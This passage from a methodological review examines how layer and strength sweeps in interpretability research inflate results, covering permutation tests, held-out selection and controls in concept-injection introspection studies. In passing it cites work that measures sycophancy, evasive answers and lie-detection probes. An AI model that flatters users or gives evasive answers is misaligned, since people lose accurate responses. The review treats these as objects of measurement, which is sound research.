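independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce 240 questions to about 83. Robbani therefore averaged the questions within each pair and flipped signs for whole pairs, going through all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations. The table shows the corrected p-values of the best layer under both treatments, along with an uncorrected test of layer 11, which Robbani had singled out before the sweep.

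| Groups defined by | Best layer, 240 questions | Corrected p | Best layer, 12 pairs | Corrected p | Layer 11 alone, 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 11 | 0.0005 | 11 | 0.066 | 0.0020 |
| Race and religion | 1 | 0.0005 | 8 | 0.122 | 0.27 |
| Age and party | 15 | 0.015 | 14 | 0.266 | 0.022 |
| Religion and party | 8 | 0.036 | 8 | 0.210 | 0.15 |
| Education and income | 9 | 0.14 | 15 | 0.822 | 0.23 |
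| Race and party | 14 | 0.18 | 4 | 0.524 | 0.11 |

Four of the six types pass at 0.05 when every question is treated as independent, and none passes when the pair is the unit of analysis. The top layer also differs between the two analyses in four of the six types. The clustering of prompts weakened these results more than the search over layers did, which both analyses already correct for.

For race and ideology, the p-value at layer 11 is 0.0020 if that layer was chosen beforehand and 0.066 if it was not. The 0.0020 remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 12 tests that Robbani ran at fixed layers, so it is good evidence if the layer was chosen first. A Bonferroni correction for all 32 layers would give 0.064, so the max-statistic test, which gave 0.066, had no advantage here. Patching replaces only what a single layer adds, so results at neighbouring layers are probably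 less correlated than when probes read the whole stream.

The size of the raw shift was a poor guide to which layers passed the question-level correction. For race and religion, layers 7 and 10 had shifts of 0.0030 and 0.0026 and failed, while layer 1 passed with a shift of only 0.0010. For religion and party, layers 11 and 12 had the largest shifts, but only layer 8 passed. Education and income had the largest shift of any type, but no layer passed. No layer passes at the level of pairs, so layers 1 and 8 are not established either. Robbani concludes that 12 pairs are too few to confirm one layer against 31 others, and that adding pairs would help but adding questions would not.

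### Fixing one statistic in advance

A researcher who chooses a single statistic before seeing the data runs only one test, so there are no multiple comparisons to correct for. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) takes this approach to benchmark contamination, where a model has seen the benchmark's questions during training. Braun trains a probe at each layer to separate the suspect questions from a reference set that the model should not have seen. The two sets can differ in wording or topic, so Braun compares the probe with a control classifier that uses only such surface features.

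An obvious statistic is the probe's largest lead over the control at any layer. In simulations without contamination, where 5% of tests should have been positive, it gave false positives 3% of the time with 96 control features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. Adding features made the control harder to fit, so its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57 and the probe's lead grew even though the model hadn't changed.

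A max-statistic test doesn't solve this problem. Shuffling removes the differences in both contamination and wording, so the shuffled results show how high the best layer scores when the two sets don't differ at all. The permutation test corrects for the number of layers, but only under that null hypothesis.

Braun's alternative is a weighted sum of the accuracies $a_\ell$ over all layers, with weights $w_\ell$ that Braun fixed in advance and that add up to zero. If $c$ is the accuracy of the control, then

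$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(a_\ell - c) = \sum_\ell w_\ell\, a_\ell,$$

so the control drops out. With weights that rise from early to late layers, the sum measures whether accuracy increases with depth. The false positive rate fell to 2.5% or less in the same simulations. It went back up to 72% when Braun made the surface differences easier to read in later layers, and to correct for this Braun subtracted a depth profile measured between two halves of the reference set.

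On real models, that last correction was very noisy, with a standard deviation across random splits 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation results. The paper's only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun included this noise, and Braun reports no contamination. Fixing the statistic removed the search over layers, but the p-value still depended on an estimate that the test had treated as exact. The test also loses sensitivity, since a sum designed to detect a steady rise could easily miss an effect confined to one middle layer.

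### Intervals that stay valid under repeated looks

Researchers also make multiple comparisons when they check their results repeatedly while adding data. Someone who patches 100 prompts, looks at the result and keeps adding prompts until it is convincing has many chances to stop at a lucky moment. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) handles this with confidence sequences. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value with probability 0.95 at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence has an interval for each sample size, and the probability that all of them contain the true value is at least 0.95.

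Asiaee's simplest version treats the permitted error $\delta$, here 0.05, as a budget. At sample size $n$ it spends

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

and these amounts add up to exactly $\delta$ over all $n$. For a score between 0 and 1, the interval extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

on either side of the measured mean. After 2,000 runs this is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval of the same type that allows only one look.

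For a sweep over $K$ components, Asiaee allows each one an error probability of $\delta/K$, which is a Bonferroni correction applied to intervals. This widens the intervals only slightly because their width depends on the error probability through a logarithm. After 2,000 runs per component, the half-width rises from 0.070 to 0.076 for 32 components and to 0.081 for 800.

A more efficient version adapts to the variance of the scores. For each possible mean, it tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value, and rules the value out once the winnings reach $1/\delta$ times the original stake. Asiaee tested this on 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that help the model identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. The betting method needed 102 runs to confirm that patching these heads recovered at least 90% of the normal behaviour on average, while the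 simple version needed 1,875. In simulations with frequent peeking, the betting intervals contained the true value in 93% to 100% of repetitions.

Intervals corrected for a whole sweep remain valid for whichever cell the researcher chooses, because if all of them contain their true values, the chosen cell's interval does too. Suppose a cell scores 0.66 on 100 prompts, with a single look at the data and the usual normal approximation. If it is the best of 32 layers, its corrected 95% interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.81. If it is the best of 800 cells, the interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.85, which includes 0.50. The interval is still centred on an inflated estimate, but it is wide enough to allow for the inflation.

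### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A brain scan is a sweep over thousands of small volumes called voxels. The standard analysis of the time did not correct for the number of voxels, so it found some whose signal predicted what was in the photographs.

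*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with an untrained BERT model, whose weights are random. It runs 300 film reviews through the model and, at each layer, correlates several summary directions of the activations with whether the review is positive. Some combinations of layer and direction are significant at 0.05. The tests are deliberately uncorrected, and according to the paper, a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction should remove these results.

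However, a probe on the same untrained model also predicts the sentiment of a review better than chance. This is harder to attribute to luck, because random weights scramble the input but don't erase it, so a review with the word "awful" still produces different activations from one without it. Shuffling the labels would probably confirm that the activations carry information about sentiment, but it wouldn't show that the network has learned anything about sentiment. Untrained networks can score well on other measures too, as they did in the study of vowels in speech models.

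The paper therefore argues that researchers should run the same analysis on networks with random weights and test the trained network against them. To test the best layer in a sweep, rather than a layer chosen in advance, the researcher would repeat the whole sweep on each random network and record its best score. If there are 20 random networks and the trained network beats them all, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Controls that need less compute randomise only one block of the network or rotate the activations at the layer of interest. Each control tests a different explanation. A partly trained network, for example, can show whether an effect appears early in training.

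According to the paper, better tests can only help so much, because several incompatible explanations often fit the same network equally well. If two pathways can each produce a behaviour on their own, a researcher could find strong evidence for one and never notice the other. More data would reduce the error in each measurement without showing which explanation is right. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that remain.

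### The case against correction

A common objection is that sweeps are exploratory, so researchers should report effect sizes and leave significance for the follow-up experiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts work that generates hypotheses. The objection holds if the follow-up happens and its result is the one the paper reports.

Relying on effect sizes is less convincing when they replace the correction in the final analysis. Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, measured how sharply the activations of two small models change direction as they write honest or evasive answers. The paper tests five kinds of prompt in each model and handles multiple testing with "effect size prioritisation" and confidence intervals. Many of the results for the larger model have p-values below 0.001 and would survive any reasonable correction, but one result that the paper highlights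 for the smaller model would not. Its p-value fell from 0.555 to 0.048 after Manson kept only answers that three automated judges had classified in the same way. The table for that model contains 11 p-values, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0045.

The largest effect in the paper is a difference of 4.15 standard deviations between two types of answer. It comes from the smallest sample, 31 answers, and has a p-value of 0.027. Groups that far apart hardly overlap, so a rank test on 31 answers would normally give a much smaller p-value. Most likely, one of the groups contained only two or three answers. An effect size estimated from so few answers could easily be far too large.

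We should expect this, because we select the largest effect size in the same way as the smallest p-value. Ranking by effect size also favours noisy cells, which produce the most extreme values. In the worked case above, it would have picked layer A.

A better argument against relying on corrected thresholds is that they miss real effects. Suppose steering at one layer raises the true rate from 0.50 to 0.60. With 100 prompts and no correction, the researcher would detect this about 62% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 32 layers, that falls to 13%, and for 800 cells to 2% or 3%. The obvious remedy is to use more prompts. With 400 per layer, the researcher would detect the effect in the corrected 32-layer sweep about 85% of the time.

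Strict thresholds have become standard in brain imaging, and published images usually show only the regions that pass and leave the rest blank, as Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Go Figure*. Readers then assume the blank regions have no effect, and two studies with similar data can seem to contradict each other because different regions happened to pass. In one of the paper's examples, the thresholded image shows a single active region on the right side of the brain. The full data also show a weaker response in the matching region on the left, so the activity is much less one-sided than it looked.

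They keep the correction but also show the results that don't pass it. They outline the regions that pass and show everything else in colours that fade as the statistic gets weaker, with estimates of effect size where possible. A heat map of a layer sweep could use the same design. If layer 14 passes and layer 15 just misses, a reader could see that the two layers' results are nearly the same, which a list of significant layers would hide.

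## Choosing a layer on one dataset and measuring it on another

A corrected test can show that a sweep found a real effect, but the best cell's score is still too high. Held-out selection removes this inflation by choosing the cell on one dataset and measuring its effect on another.

1. Before the sweep, divide the examples into a selection set and a test set.
2. Run the whole sweep on the selection set and pick the best cell.
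3. Fix its layer, position and strength, along with any other setting that came out of the search.
4. Measure that one cell on the test set, once, and report the result.

Chance that raised a cell's score on the selection set doesn't carry over to new prompts, so the error in the cell's test score averages zero. In the running example, the best of 800 cells with no effect would average 0.50 on the test set, compared with 0.66 on the selection set. The p-value on the test set needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because the researcher tests only one cell there.

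For steering, measuring the chosen cell on a thousand new prompts adds just over 1% to the sweep's 80,000 responses and gives a standard error of 0.016. Holding out prompts is a bigger problem when they are scarce, because every prompt in the test set is one fewer for choosing the cell. If the selection set is noisy, researchers will sometimes choose a mediocre cell. Its test score is still right on average for that cell, but lower than the best cell could achieve.

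A separate test set protects against selection bias only the first time the researcher looks at the test score. If they dislike the score and go back to adjust the sweep, they are using the test set for selection too.

### Nested cross-validation

When researchers have only a few hundred examples, they often use cross-validation instead of a single split. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train a probe on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until they have scored a probe on each part. This gives a fair score for a layer chosen in advance. But if they cross-validate every layer and report the highest average, the result is inflated because they used the same scores to choose the layer and to evaluate it.

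In nested cross-validation, the researcher splits the data into parts and repeats the choice of layer for each one. They set the part aside, cross-validate all the layers on the remaining data, and pick the best layer. They then train a probe at that layer on all the remaining data and score it on the part they set aside. The final result is the average of these scores.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses nested cross-validation for probes that predict whether a model's code will be correct before the model writes it. With 444 programming tasks and 50 outer splits, the inner loop chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in 8, and other layers in the remaining 13. The average outer score therefore measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than the performance of layer 30. A researcher who needs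 a single layer can run the inner selection once on all the data and use the outer average to estimate how well the resulting probe will work.

Nested cross-validation corrects for selection only when the choice is made inside the inner loop. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses probes to predict how a model will respond to 100 prompts about conflicting values. Each probe has 8,192 inputs, so it could fit 100 examples perfectly even if the labels were random. An inner loop chooses how strongly to penalise large weights, and a permutation test reruns the full procedure on shuffled labels 200 times at each layer. This accounts for the choice of penalty but not the choice of layer, so a claim about the best layer tested would still need a max-statistic test or another level of nesting.

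### Splits by template, topic or item

Choosing a layer on one dataset and measuring it on another works only if the errors in the two sets are independent. Prompts often come in groups, such as 20 questions built from one template, and a random split puts some of each group in both sets. A layer that happens to work well for those templates will then score highest on the selection set and do well on the test set too.

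Suppose a sweep covers 32 independent layers with 10 templates and 20 prompts per template. Steering has no average effect at any layer, but at each layer it works better on some templates than others, so results from the same template have a correlation of 0.1. The researcher splits the prompts at random, with 10 from every template in each half. The layer that scores best on the selection half has an average success rate of about 0.64 there and about 0.58 on the test half, although its true rate over all possible templates is 0.50. If the researcher instead puts five whole templates in each half, the test score averages 0.50.

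A correct split therefore keeps each group whole. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the two halves of each contrasting pair together when it cross-validates 32 layers. Acharya and colleagues, who probed for spelling, split their data by word, so no test word appeared in the training data. The small inflation they found did not consistently grow with the number of layers in the model. The correlation ranged from −0.57 to 0.48 across tasks and was mostly negative, so layer selection doesn't explain why larger models scored better.

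The right group to split by depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) split their sentences by topic, with four pairs on each. Three native authors per language wrote the texts, each covering different topics. A split by topic tests whether a result holds for new topics, but the same author can appear on both sides of the split. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the topic from that of the author.

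### Brain recordings

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* measures how much held-out selection changes the results of a layer sweep. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The study probes six networks trained on EEG recordings, five public and one built in-house, along with an untrained copy of each. It uses three tasks. In APAVA, the probes predict whether a recording comes from someone with Alzheimer's disease, and in BCI IV 2a and Lee2019, they predict which movement a person is imagining.

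This gives 36 combinations of network and task. For each one, the researchers trained a probe at every layer, chose the layer with the best validation score, and measured it on the test data. They compared the result with the usual shortcut of reporting the best test score across layers.

The average drop of 0.034 under held-out selection comes mostly from a few large drops, the largest being 0.191. The median is only 0.017, and in 10 of the 36 combinations the two methods give the same score. The average drop is 0.075 on APAVA, compared with 0.016 on BCI IV 2a and 0.011 on Lee2019. APAVA has by far the smallest test set, with 159 five-second windows from four people. Each person has one diagnosis, so those windows carry much less information than 159 independent examples. Some of the drop may also be real, since a stage that works well for the people in the validation data may not suit these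 four.

Layer sweeps often lead to the claim that an intermediate layer carries more usable information than the output layer. Choosing the layer by its test score favors this claim, because the output layer is one of the candidates and the chosen layer can never score below it. In 9 of the 36 combinations, an intermediate layer chosen by test score beat the output layer, but one chosen on validation data trailed it by more than 0.01. For the network LuMamba, a lead of 0.006 on APAVA became a deficit of 0.139.

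In 11 combinations, an intermediate stage kept its lead over the output. The largest lead was 0.202, for the in-house network on Lee2019, where an early stage scored about 0.71 and the output about 0.51. Held-out selection didn't reduce this lead, so it is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of stage. But the untrained copy of the same network has a lead of 0.183, so most of the lead must come from the architecture, in which the early filters keep a useful signal that the later layers lose. Five of the 11 leads are in untrained networks.

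Another problem with the Lee2019 result is that the researchers had already used Lee2019 to decide which designs to keep, including the early filters, while building the in-house network. The validation split came later, so it couldn't undo those decisions. The researchers acknowledge using the benchmark this way and describe the study as exploratory.

Choosing a stage on held-out data can also be unstable when several stages have nearly the same validation score. In two runs with the network LUNA on APAVA, the measured benefit of pretraining was 0.011 and 0.104, because near-ties led to different stages being chosen.

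### Repeating the selection many times

Since one split can mislead, some researchers repeat the selection over many splits, as *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) does for activation patching. Its prompts redefine a familiar word, for instance by stating that "small" means "big", and then ask for a synonym of "small". The score is how strongly the model prefers "big" to "tiny". A neutral version replaces "small" with a word that has only weak associations, which usually strengthens the preference for "big".

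Wang patched activations from the neutral prompt into the original prompt at three positions: the redefined word, its new meaning, and the word in the later question. Scores are normalised so that 0 means no change and 1 means the neutral prompt's score. Patching all three positions gave scores of 0.92 to 1.06 in five small models. Patching only the best pair at the same layer gave scores 0.11 to 0.36 lower.

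These figures come from using the same items to choose the layer and measure the effect. Wang therefore split the items randomly into two parts 200 times, each time using one part to choose the layer, the positions and the site within the layer, and the other to measure the advantage over the best pair.

| Model | Items | Advantage of three positions, all items | Average advantage, held-out items | 95% interval across splits |
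|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-IT | 32 | 0.33 | 0.31 | −0.01 to 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 14 | 0.36 | 0.19 | −0.11 to 0.58 |
| OLMo-1B | 32 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.28 |

The advantage barely changes in the four models with 32 items and falls by almost half in the one with 14. We would expect this if the layer choice is noisier with fewer items, although one model is weak evidence. The 200 splits show how much the result depends on which items are used to choose the layer, but they do not count as 200 replications because they reuse the same 14 or 32 items.

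Testing on held-out items also doesn't make the comparison fair, because Wang compared the patches at the layer that suited the three-position patch. Patching only the redefined word and the word in the question also works well at that pair's own best layer, which is near the input. These are the only two words that differ between the prompts, so patching them early comes close to replacing one prompt with the other. This is a good reason to be less interested in the early layers, but the advantage of three positions still holds only at certain layers.

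A separate control gives better evidence that the third position matters. Wang kept the other two patches but took the activation for the new meaning from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases. But the replacement usually came from an item with a different target word, so the control can't show whether recovery fell because the right word was missing or because its link to the redefined word was missing.

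Said and colleagues tested whether two samples of text give the same steering direction for pleased versus annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They measured this by split-half agreement, the cosine similarity between directions from two halves of a set of topics, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They divided the same 25 topics in 20 different ways, each time choosing the layer with the highest agreement on ten topics and measuring agreement on the other 15.

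When they took activations from the final token, English had the highest agreement and Yoruba the lowest in all 77 comparisons they could complete, across four models. When they averaged over tokens, this order held in 56 of 65. The 77 comparisons share their texts, so they are much weaker evidence than 77 new datasets would be, but the order clearly doesn't depend on a lucky split of these topics.

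The individual scores varied far more. For one model's English directions, averaged over tokens, the main division gave an agreement of 0.473, the lowest of the 20, compared with a median of 0.717. The chosen layer also varied, with 2 to 13 different layers for each combination of model, language and method. A paper that used only the main division could have ranked the languages correctly but reported a misleading score and layer.

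With only 40 pairs of sentences for selection, it made little difference whether the layer was chosen for agreement or for accuracy. Said and colleagues also trained probes at the layer with the best accuracy in cross-validation that never split a topic across folds. In 12 comparisons on the final token, these probes were more accurate on the evaluation topics than probes at the layer chosen for agreement in four cases, less accurate in four, and equally accurate in four.

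### Different layers with the same accuracy

A chosen layer can do well on new data without being special. *BLADE* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops a model's reasoning when a probe predicts that the model can already answer correctly. The probe reads four of the model's 36 layers, and a training procedure picks which four. The paper reports ten runs of this procedure on one fixed data split for each of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B.

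The runs picked mostly different layers. The overlap between two sets is the number of layers in both divided by the number in either, so two sets of four with one layer in common have an overlap of 1/7, or 0.14. The average overlap was 0.119 for the larger model and 0.133 for the smaller, while choosing four layers at random would give about 0.07. But the probes' AUROC on validation data hardly changed between runs, averaging 0.871 (standard deviation 0.004) for the larger model and 0.866 (standard deviation 0.003) for the smaller.

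The final system used the four layers chosen most often across the runs. On the test questions, Qwen3-8B answered 75.2% correctly with an average of 5,896 tokens. With random sets of four layers, it answered 74.6% correctly with 5,945 tokens. Single layers were less accurate and varied more, from 73.3% with 5,759 tokens for the best to 71.4% with 6,460 for the worst. So depth matters somewhat, but many sets of four layers work about equally well. Fu and colleagues suggest that the same information is present at many depths, and warn against interpreting the chosen layers as critical to the mechanism.

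In such a case, choosing the layer on one dataset and measuring it on another supports the claim that the probe works, but gives little evidence about where the model stores the information. Repeating the selection and reporting how often each layer is chosen would show readers how consistently the same layer is selected.

A result can also replicate on new data because of something other than the property of interest. Said and colleagues excluded any layer where the sentiment direction was too similar to a direction for sentence length. Without this rule, their procedure would have picked layer 2 for one model's Yoruba texts, where agreement on the selection topics was 0.943 and the similarity to the length direction was 0.997. Agreement would probably have been high on new topics too, since their sentences also differ in length.

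A layer that does well on validation data may still do poorly on data from another source. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) used validation data to choose layers 4 and 5 of a large Llama model for two lie-detection probes, but the probes did poorly on most other test sets.

### Choosing the layer before steering

A researcher can avoid much of the search by choosing the layer with a criterion that doesn't involve steering. For their shortcut, Hundia and colleagues project the training activations onto the steering direction at each layer, which gives one number per example, and compute

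$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(v_+ + v_-)/2}},$$

where $m_+$ and $v_+$ are the mean and variance for examples that show the behaviour, and $m_-$ and $v_-$ are those for examples that don't. A $d'$ of 3 means that the two groups are about three standard deviations apart.

Steering only at the layer with the highest $d'$ takes five runs instead of the 110 in the full search, and trying the three layers with the highest $d'$ takes 15. Both shortcuts still use validation data to choose the strength, and the second also uses it to choose among the three layers. The table gives the median share of the full search's improvement that each shortcut achieved on test data.

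| Task and source of the steering vector | Highest $d'$, 5 runs | Three highest, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The 83% covers all 15 combinations of model and behaviour, including five in which the shortcut matched the full search exactly. In the other ten, the median was 69%.

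The smaller search also makes better use of the validation set, provided that $d'$ hasn't excluded the good layers, because there are fewer chances to pick a cell by luck. If the errors are independent and no cell has a real effect, the average inflation falls from about 0.18 for 110 cells to 0.12 for 15 and 0.08 for five.

The shortcut sometimes misses the layers that work best. In multiple choice, it did worst on hallucination, where the model accepts a false premise and makes up details. For Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked layer raised the rate of such answers from 0.36 to 0.48, while the full search reached 0.80. In free text, with a vector from the last prompt token, the same model scored 0.44 for hallucination at the top-ranked layer, 0.60 with the best of three, and 0.97 with the full search. For Qwen3.5-9B, with vectors from the last response token, even the best of three layers fell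 far short of the full search on three of the five behaviours.

In one multiple-choice case, sycophancy in Llama, steering at the chosen layer lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.82. That is a drop of two answers out of 50, and the full search gained only one, so this case is weak evidence for or against the shortcut. Each free-text test had only 32 examples, so the individual percentages are even less certain than the medians.

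A high $d'$ does not guarantee that a layer will be good for steering. Vectors built at the last prompt token had the highest values, from 15.6 to 29.3, yet choosing the layer with the highest $d'$ was less reliable for them than for vectors averaged over the response, whose $d'$ never exceeded 6.9. The two groups of prompts had different system instructions, one asking for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. The activations may therefore separate easily because the instructions differ, even at layers where adding the difference between the activations has little effect on the response.

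## Sweeps over intervention strength and the controls they need

Steering strength differs from layer and position because a large enough push in any direction changes almost any output. The best result in a strength sweep may therefore come from general disruption of the model. Held-out prompts don't rule this out, because the disruption affects new prompts too. Researchers also need controls, such as steering in other directions at the same strength or asking other questions under the same steering.

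### Scaling and coherence limits

The effect of a push depends on the length of the added vector relative to the activation,

$$r = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

Most current models rescale the residual stream to a roughly constant length before each attention or MLP block. If the added vector $v$ is at right angles to the original residual stream $h$, and $r = \|v\|/\|h\|$, rescaling multiplies the original content by $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, which is 0.71 at $r=1$, 0.32 at $r=3$ and 0.10 at $r=10$. At high strengths, later layers therefore receive mostly the added vector and little of the prompt.

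A value of $\alpha$ is hard to interpret without this ratio. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (*Playing Devil's Advocate*, 2026) tried to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. They swept strengths up to 5,000 in Gemma 2 27B but only up to 500 in Qwen 3 32B, whose activations are smaller. Activations also tend to grow with depth, so a fixed $\alpha$ is a larger relative change at early layers than at late ones. Fixing $r$ instead removes this difference.

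Intervention strength can also be compared with the size of a change that the model makes by itself. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how far an activation moves when the examples in a prompt have the right answers instead of shuffled ones. The vectors that steered well were 77 times as long as this natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Shrinking them to the natural length almost eliminated the effect.

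Reversing the sign of an intervention is a quick check for disruption. Kelkar and colleagues scored sycophancy as the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other answer. Without steering, Qwen scored 3.00. Adding a random vector at strength 200 lowered the score by an average of 0.76 over ten vectors, and subtracting it lowered the score by an average of 1.10. An effect that depended on direction would have changed sign, but the part common to both signs is −0.93 and the part that reverses is 0.17. Disruption probably weakens any preference a model has, and Qwen starts with a strong preference for agreeing, so disruption looks like a reduction in sycophancy.

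Researchers often limit the intervention strength to the range where the model's output still makes sense. Kelkar and colleagues chose strengths using a rule without this limit. For a Pacifist role vector, the rule gave the highest strength in Qwen's range, where the model repeated "the truth that is the truth". They left this result out of the main comparison.

Choosing the limit after seeing the results is another selection. Suppose that requiring 90% of answers to be coherent stops a sweep at strength 4, while requiring 50% allows strength 8. Both limits are defensible, so a researcher who has seen the effect at each strength can choose the limit that gives the more impressive result. To avoid this, the researcher can fix the limit beforehand or choose it on the selection set along with the strength.

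### Asking a model about an injected thought

The results of concept-injection experiments depend heavily on their controls. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published online in October 2025) tested whether Claude models could report a change to their own activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a prompt about a word such as "dust", subtracted the average activations for other words, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it was asked whether it detected an injected "thought". A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed detection and named the right concept. The claim also had to come before the first mention of the concept, so that the model couldn't infer the injection from its own text.

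Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. The production models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection.

Each layer had 50 concepts, so the 20% is probably somewhat inflated, but luck in the search can't explain it. Zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If injection left the rate at 3%, the chance of ten or more successes in 50 trials would be about two in a million at any one setting. It is harder to tell whether the model detects anything, because an injection might simply make it answer "yes" more often, and trials without an injection can't test for that.

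As a control, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose usual answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Random vectors had to match the length of a concept vector at strength 8 before the model reported anything, and then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. But the negatives of the concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as the concept vectors. Detection may therefore not require a vector that represents a recognisable concept.

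### When unrelated questions shift as much

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, asked the unrelated questions at every setting of a sweep on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The sweep covered eight layers and five strengths, with 100 runs at each of the 40 settings. For each run they recorded the logits of "YES" and "NO", the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

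Judged by the detection question alone, the best setting was layer 0 and strength 5, where accuracy was 97.3% after an adjustment for the model's usual preference for "NO". At this setting, the injection raised the score of "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across the 40 settings, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

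The correlation could be that high even if one shift were always twice the other. The difference between the two shifts is better evidence, and it averaged −0.01 with a spread of 0.03. In this model, the shift towards "YES" provides no evidence about detection. It also didn't make "YES" the more likely answer on average, because the model started with a preference of 3.96 for "NO".

The vectors all had length 1 before scaling, so strength 5 was probably a much larger change relative to the activations at layer 0 than at layer 30. This may partly explain why only the earliest layers showed a large shift.

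Hahami and colleagues then used tasks in which a tendency to say "yes" would not help. In one, they injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. Accuracy reached 88% at layer 2 and strength 5, compared with 10% expected by chance. They tested 77 settings with at least 500 predictions each. If the model were guessing and its predictions were independent, the highest accuracy among those settings would average only about 13%. In another task, the model picked the sentence with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

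The model's answer therefore contains information about the injection's location and strength, at least for injections at early layers. But the model may not need special access to its own states to give such an answer. After an injection at layer 2, attention from all 32 heads in the next layer increased most towards the altered sentence, as it might for any unusual text. Hahami and colleagues call the ability partial introspection and attribute it to general-purpose mechanisms.

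### When factual questions barely move

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a much more specific effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept at layers 21 to 42 with strength 20 during the first turn of a conversation, then removed it before asking the question. When the prompt gave no further information, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

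The factual controls moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probability near 0% or 100% hardly changes when the logits shift. Going from 0.8% to 39.9% takes a logit shift of about 4.4. The same shift would raise a probability of 0.001% to only 0.08%, but would raise one of 50% to about 99%.

Questions without a clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are therefore a better control. Their average probability of "yes" was about 50% without steering, and it moved by at most 8.0 points. A uniform shift of 4.4 would have moved it far more, provided that the individual questions also started near 50%. (An average of 50% could come from confident answers in both directions.)

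Answers to four questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions they shifted more than answers to the introspection question, though not in the condition where the introspection answers shifted by 39.1 points. Some of the effect may therefore come from injection changing answers the model was unsure about.

Replacing the concept vectors with random noise of the same length reduced the average increase in the probability of "yes" from 21.1 to 0.24 percentage points across 16 prompts, nine concepts and ten seeds. On the prompt where noise had its largest effect, it raised the probability by 10.9 points, compared with 45.1 for the concept vectors.

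Pearson-Vogel has explained that the team's first choice was to inject into the middle third of the model's layers, on theoretical grounds. A later sweep found a range with a stronger signal, but the team didn't adopt it because steering there lost other desirable properties. On this account, selecting layers did not inflate the headline result. In an early version of the experiment, raising the strength from 20 to 500 made the model say "yes" about half the time even without the explanation, but at that strength it also said "yes" to half of the control questions.

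The two studies are compatible, since they used different models, vectors and layers. The Llama result shows that an apparent detection can come entirely from a general shift towards "yes", but it can't show that this happened in Qwen or Claude. The Qwen result makes it unlikely that a uniform shift or a generic disturbance fully explains the apparent detection at that strength. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the model can report on interventions, not that it monitors its own states.

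### Questions that resemble the test

A control question about breathing underwater differs from the detection question in many ways. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used more closely matched control questions in Qwen3-235B, testing 821 concepts at each of 75 combinations of layer and strength. The model showed little tendency to answer "yes" to plain factual questions. But at many layers it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself.

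Lederman and Mahowald then focused on settings where the question about another model got few "yes" answers. At one of these, layer 30 and strength 6, the model still reported in 29% of coherent trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the selected layers, the detection question got more "yes" answers than the hands or cow questions, which supports an effect beyond the bias toward "yes". They hadn't used the hands or cow questions to choose the settings, so this check is fairer than repeating the comparison they had used.

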